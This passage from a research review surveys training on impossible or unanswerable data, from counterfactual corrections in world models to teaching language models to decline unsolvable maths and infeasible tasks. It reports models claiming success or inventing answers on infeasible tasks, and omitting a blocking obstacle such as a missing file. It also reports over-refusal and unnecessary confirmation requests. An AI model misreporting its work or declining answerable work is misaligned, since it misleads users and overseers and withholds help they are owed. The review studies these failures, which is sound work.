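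For example, a model predicts that a boat will travel 4 m at low power and 6 m at high power. The boat then runs at low power and travels only 3 m because of the current. At high power, it would have travelled about 3 + 6 − 4 = 5 m. The world model alone would still predict 6 m because it doesn't use the observed outcome to account for the current.

The correction is exact when the action and the disturbance simply add. When they act as separate forces, it is approximately right over short periods, because neither has had much time to change the conditions under which the other acts. In that case, the share of the disturbance's effect that the correction leaves unexplained is roughly proportional to the square of the duration, so halving the duration cuts that share to about a quarter.

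The assumption fails if the boat travelled 3 m because a worn motor delivered three-quarters of the usual distance. At high power, the boat would then have travelled 4.5 m, not 5 m. The method also assumes that nothing collides during the step, that the recorded actions cover the alternatives in question, and that whoever chose them wasn't reacting to something hidden from the model.

The researchers tested the correction in simulators, where they could replay an event with the same hidden disturbance but a different action. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that each method explained, in four simulators: a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a reaching arm and a liquid-carrying task.

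| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Assume the other action has the same outcome | 7% to 44% |
| World model alone | 38% to 46% |
| Exact simulator, averaged over possible disturbances | 49% to 51% |
| World model with the correction | 86% to 96% |

The third row is the most informative comparison because it shows that a method using the exact physics did far worse than an imperfect model given the actual outcome. Applying the correction with outcomes from different disturbances reduced R² to between −15% and 6%, so the improvement comes from information about the particular event.

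The best results required labelled examples for converting image features into positions and angles. The correction reached 73% to 94% when applied directly to the features. Reaching 90% to 94% with an underwater vehicle required 16 times as much training data.

The correction failed in cases that violated its assumptions. In a block-pushing task, the disturbance could determine whether the pusher touched the block. Even with exact averages from the simulator, the correction gave R² values between −44% and 6% for the block's velocity, compared with 20% to 39% for ignoring the outcome. The correction also did worse than the world model alone when a fault scaled the robot hand's commands, as a worn motor does. A user would need to know something about the fault before trusting the correction, because ordinary recordings can reveal some violations of the assumptions but can't rule them out.

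A simulator can help with this limit by running the same event twice with different actions. Adding false worlds to the training data wouldn't remove the limit, because they would supply only more events with one action each. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train models on such pairs of runs, or invert an ordinary diffusion model when pairs aren't available. They use the predictions to separate the effect of an action from luck when training a policy. Several counterfactual accounts may fit the same data, but they argue that any one of them is enough to keep this kind of training unbiased. A counterfactual can therefore be useful for learning even if it isn't a reliable account of what would have happened to a particular boat.

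### Task success and belief

A robot that works under many levels of gravity may not have learned what gravity is. Peng and colleagues tested a policy without memory, which succeeded in 67% of real-world attempts even though it had no record of earlier motion from which to infer friction or mass. It must have relied largely on movements that work across a range of conditions.

The OpenAI team looked for more direct evidence by training probes to tell from the policy's memory whether a physical quantity was above or below average. At the start of an attempt, the probes did no better than chance. Within seconds, they classified the cube's size correctly more than 80% of the time, but its mass only 50% to 60% of the time, even though mass varied more than fourfold. The policy could evidently handle cubes of very different weights while storing little about weight that the probes could read.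 The team suggests that size matters more to the task.

The policy did use its memory, since wiping it partway through a simulated attempt made the next flip slower. Changing the physics while leaving the memory intact caused more failures than wiping it, probably because the policy was still acting on what it had inferred about the old physics. This is reasonable evidence that the policy had something like a belief about the current world, but it doesn't show which worlds the policy would treat as impossible. A policy outputs only movements, and one trained at gravities from 6 to 14 should not treat 7 as unusual. Measuring surprise at a rising object, as Garrido and colleagues did with staged videos, would test more directly what a model treats as impossible.

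In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a model on simulated collisions between two discs, along with versions in which one disc's velocity had been changed. They then altered the model's internal state once, in only 4 of 192 possible directions, and let it continue unaided. It followed the intended new path for 12 steps. This is better evidence that the model uses the information than a successful probe, which only reads the internal state. However, the effect soon spread beyond those four directions, and a similar test with changes of position failed its controls.

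## Questions and tasks with no right answer, in experiments and released models

Almost all the training data described so far has a right answer, even if that answer holds only inside a false passage or a simulator with the wrong gravity. Developers can also train a model on inputs that have no right answer and reward it for spreading its probability evenly or for saying that it can't answer. This targets confidence more directly than any other use of impossible data.

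### Foreign pictures and an even spread

A classifier that sorts pictures into ten categories, such as cars and trucks, has to divide its probability among those ten even when the picture shows a house number. Ordinary training doesn't determine how it should do this, and the result is often a confident answer. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added foreign pictures to the training data and used the loss

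−log f_y(x) + λ × [−(1 ÷ k) Σ log f_c(x′)]

Here x is an ordinary picture whose right category is y, x′ is a foreign picture, k is the number of categories, f_c is the probability the model gives category c, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The second term is smallest when every category gets a probability of 1/k. With ten categories, it is 2.3 for an even spread and 4.2 when one category gets 91% and the others get 1% each.

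The researchers finetuned their classifiers on varied pictures from the web and tested them on other kinds of foreign pictures. To measure calibration, they made half of each test set foreign and counted every answer on a foreign picture as wrong. The original classifiers already had a standard correction for overconfidence.

| Familiar pictures | Chance that a foreign picture gets less confidence than a familiar one | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
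|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0% → 100.0% | 10.9 → 2.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 89.3% → 97.8% | 12.6 → 5.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 73.1% → 87.9% | 11.3 → 6.5 points |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 categories) | 64.9% → 92.2% | 9.0 → 4.8 points |

Discrimination and calibration both improved, and accuracy barely fell. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on familiar pictures rose from 5.16% to 5.27%. But the calibration figures combine familiar and foreign pictures, so they don't show whether confidence on familiar pictures became any more accurate.

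The method helped little when the foreign pictures closely resembled the familiar ones. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, tested on photographs of 69 other kinds, the chance in the middle column rose only from 61.5% to 63.1%. The training pictures also mattered. When Hendrycks and colleagues made foreign pictures by adding noise to familiar ones, the classifier memorised the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. Impossible events in text are usually a hard case because a sentence about chilling a drink with fire looks much more like ordinary text than a house number looks like a truck.

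An even spread is also a poor target for a language model writing an answer, because choosing each word at random would produce gibberish. An even spread makes more sense when a request has many equally good answers, such as "tell me a random city". In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to draw random numbers from 24 kinds of probability distribution. On 12 other kinds, the typical distance between the models' numbers and the requested distribution fell by a factor of two to four. The models also gave more varied answers to open-ended requests in ordinary language, although some got worse at arithmetic. The researchers distinguish this skill from knowing when an answer is uncertain. For example, a model that can name cities at random could still give a wrong birthday with high confidence.

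### Reading questions without an answer

For most questions, the natural way for a language model to express doubt is to say that it can't answer. In 2018, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released SQuAD 2.0, an early large dataset for teaching this. They took a reading test in which every answer was a phrase from a passage and added more than 50,000 questions that the passages didn't answer. Online workers wrote these to resemble the answerable questions, and each passage contained a phrase that could plausibly be the answer. A system that scored 86% on the original test, measured by the overlap between its answers and the right ones, scored 66% on the new one. The added questions were closely related to their passages, unlike the examples with unrelated passages that Neeman and colleagues' model learned to reject almost every time.

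### Reinforcement finetuning on solvable mathematics

Developers now improve many models' reasoning by reinforcement finetuning, in which a model attempts problems and gets a reward when its final answer is right. If every problem has an answer, the model never gets a reward for declining to answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect of this on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition problems, each with an added instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

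Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterwards. Three of the four models declined at most 1% of the unanswerable mathematics problems in each of two tests after the training. Even before it, the models declined no more than about a fifth of unanswerable questions on average. The counts included only answers with the exact words "I don't know", so they left out answers that pointed out the missing information in some other way.

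To restore the habit, Shi and colleagues had another model, o3-mini, make solvable problems unsolvable. It could delete a necessary fact, make one vague, add a condition that contradicted the others, refer to something the problem never mentioned, or remove the question. If no change seemed suitable, it could leave the problem alone. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the edited problems and judged 87% of them satisfactory, so the training probably rewarded "I don't know" on some problems that still had answers.

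In one edited problem, someone writes consecutive positive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. In the original, the numbers started at 1, which makes the answer 7. Without that fact, the numbers could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while a model trained with unsolvable problems replied "I don't know".

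The second model's reasoning still relied on the false claim that infinitely many combinations of starting number and length would fit. Only four do, with 7, 21, 37 and 40 as the erased numbers. The reward depends only on the final answer, so it can reinforce a correct refusal that rests on a false argument.

### What the reward encourages

In the mixed training, a model earned 1 point for a right answer to a solvable problem or for declining an unsolvable one, and 0 for anything else. Let u be the probability that a problem is unsolvable, given everything the model can tell about it, and let a be the model's chance of answering correctly if the problem is solvable. Then

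average reward for answering = (1 − u) × a

average reward for declining = u

Declining pays better when u is greater than a ÷ (1 + a).

| Chance of a right answer if the problem is solvable | Declining pays when u is above |
|---|---|
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 5% | 5% |

In ordinary reinforcement finetuning, u is always zero, so even a hopeless guess is at least as good as declining. Kalai and colleagues criticised the same incentive in benchmarks. Mixing in unsolvable problems only partly removes it. If a model can tell that a problem is solvable, it should still guess, however unlikely the guess is to be right. But if a tenth of the problems are unsolvable and the model can't tell which, it should decline any problem it has only a 5% chance of solving. The reward therefore encourages the model to refuse some hard but solvable problems, which lowers accuracy only slightly because it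 would have got most of them wrong.

### What the unsolvable problems restored and cost

The main experiment replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones. Each pair of figures in the table compares a model trained only on solvable problems with one trained on the mixture.

| Model | Declined, edited competition problems | Declined, word problems from people | Declined, factual questions | Mean accuracy, five solvable tests |
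|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

The three larger models learned to distinguish unsolvable mathematics problems from solvable ones fairly well. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 90% of the edited problems but still solved 85% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, so it wasn't declining everything. The results in the second column are good evidence that the models hadn't just learned to recognise o3-mini's editing, because people had labelled the problems in that column.

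The smallest model hardly changed when 10% of its training problems were unsolvable, but at 30% it declined about 90% of unanswerable questions. Larger shares could lower other models' accuracy on solvable tests. When half the problems were unsolvable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on these tests fell from about 55% to 45%, and the Llama model's fell from about 36% to 25%.

Refusals may not explain all of the small accuracy losses at 10%. The smallest model refused almost no mathematics problems, yet its score on a 2023 competition fell from 57% to 47%. That test has only 40 problems, so chance could explain much of the drop. Having fewer solvable problems to learn from could also explain much of it.

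After training on mathematics alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of 1,032 factual questions without a known answer, such as where all aliens are located. This transfer to factual questions is the most striking result and the hardest to interpret. Shi and colleagues conclude that their models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But the experiment included no answerable factual questions, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. Both 7-billion-parameter Qwen models declined these questions more often than the kind of problem they had trained on. Questions about aliens may be easier to recognise as unanswerable, or the models may have become too ready to decline anything that wasn't mathematics.

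Training a model to decline when information is missing may not prevent some errors, because the model has the knowledge it needs but doesn't use it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions with similar traps, models from four developers had error rates from 3.6% to 36.4%. In a separate test, models had to work out which of two scientists fitted a description, and they often chose the wrong one even though they correctly answered a direct question about the deciding fact.

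### Infeasible tasks in the training of GPT-5

At least one developer has trained a released model on tasks that can't be completed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gave its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access. In others, a web browser or another tool was switched off or returned errors. A third group left out something essential, such as the image a question referred to. Earlier models had often invented answers or claimed success in such cases.

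OpenAI compared the new model with o3, its previous reasoning model:

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers, coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive answers, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers, missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions declined, AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

The model improved most on tests that closely resemble its training tasks. AbstentionBench, which outside researchers built from underspecified and unanswerable questions, is a better test of transfer. On that benchmark, the share of unanswerable questions that the model failed to decline fell only from 56% to 47%. The improvement on missing images could therefore come largely from practice with missing images, and much less from a general awareness of what can't be answered.

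OpenAI has continued to test for the problem. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers deception in coding and the use of a broken search tool. In November 2026, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. If an instruction is enough to make a model report a missing file, the model had probably detected that the file was missing but left this out of its response to the user.

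### How often released models guess

Factual questions with known answers show whether a model declines when it doesn't know. The GPT-5 card includes results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, which the models answered without web search. The table counts the remaining questions as declined.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
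| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

The same developer released the two GPT-5 models at the same time, but the smaller one guessed far less often on questions it couldn't answer. The larger model guessed almost as often as o3, though it was much better at reporting that an image was missing. A model's tendency to report that a task is infeasible seems partly separate from its tendency to report that it lacks a fact.

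Leading models still differed widely in late 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis calls the measure in the last column the hallucination rate and reports it for its AA-Omniscience test. In November, it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

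A lower rate doesn't always mean fewer wrong answers. On 100 questions, a model that could answer 60 and had a rate of 59% would give about 24 wrong answers, the same number as a model that could answer only 20 and had a rate of 30%.

### Why released models can't isolate the cause

Comparisons between different companies' models don't show that a particular kind of training data caused the low guessing rates, because the models differ in size, pretraining text, finetuning, reward rules and the amount of reasoning they do before answering. Any of these could change how often a model guesses. A company could also lower the rate by instructing the model to decline when in doubt, without using any impossible data.

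Comparing two models from one company doesn't solve most of these problems. Between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI also trained for more accurate recall, better use of web browsing and less flattery of users. Training on infeasible tasks probably contributed to the fall from 87% to 9% on missing images, because that test closely resembles the training tasks. But the system card doesn't include a version of gpt-5-thinking trained without those tasks, so we can't tell how much of the fall they caused.

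Isolating the effect would require training two copies of a model, one on infeasible tasks with a reward for admitting failure and the other on feasible versions of the same tasks. Shi and colleagues' comparison of 0% and 10% unsolvable problems is close to this design, so it is better causal evidence than any comparison of released models, even though its models are small and old.

### The cost of declining too often

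A test with only unanswerable questions can't detect over-refusal, which is declining questions that the model could have answered. The AbstentionBench figures above have this limitation because they give only the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined. The unlearning experiments had a related problem, since refusal-trained models probably scored too well on HaluEval.

Over-refusal matters more when unanswerable questions are rare. Suppose a model declines 90% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. If 100 out of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, it will decline 90 of them and 45 answerable ones. If only 10 are unanswerable, it will decline 9 of them and about 50 answerable ones, so most of its refusals will be mistakes. The share of unsolvable problems that works well in training may be much higher than the share in ordinary use.

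The harm done by a wrong answer also matters. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 2 percentage points fewer right answers than o4-mini and 49 points fewer wrong ones. If each right answer earns 1 point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.04 points. For factual questions like these, a user would prefer the model that guesses only if they considered wrong answers almost harmless. Gekhman and colleagues' training on "I don't know" answers had a similar effect on right and wrong answers.

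Declining is more disruptive when a model is carrying out a long task, because each unnecessary stop requires a person to step in. OpenAI added a measure to its tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking of how often the model asked for unnecessary confirmation, a behaviour it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. A developer who rewards models for admitting that a task is infeasible would also need to run a test like this, because a model could do well on tests for hidden obstacles by giving up too soon.
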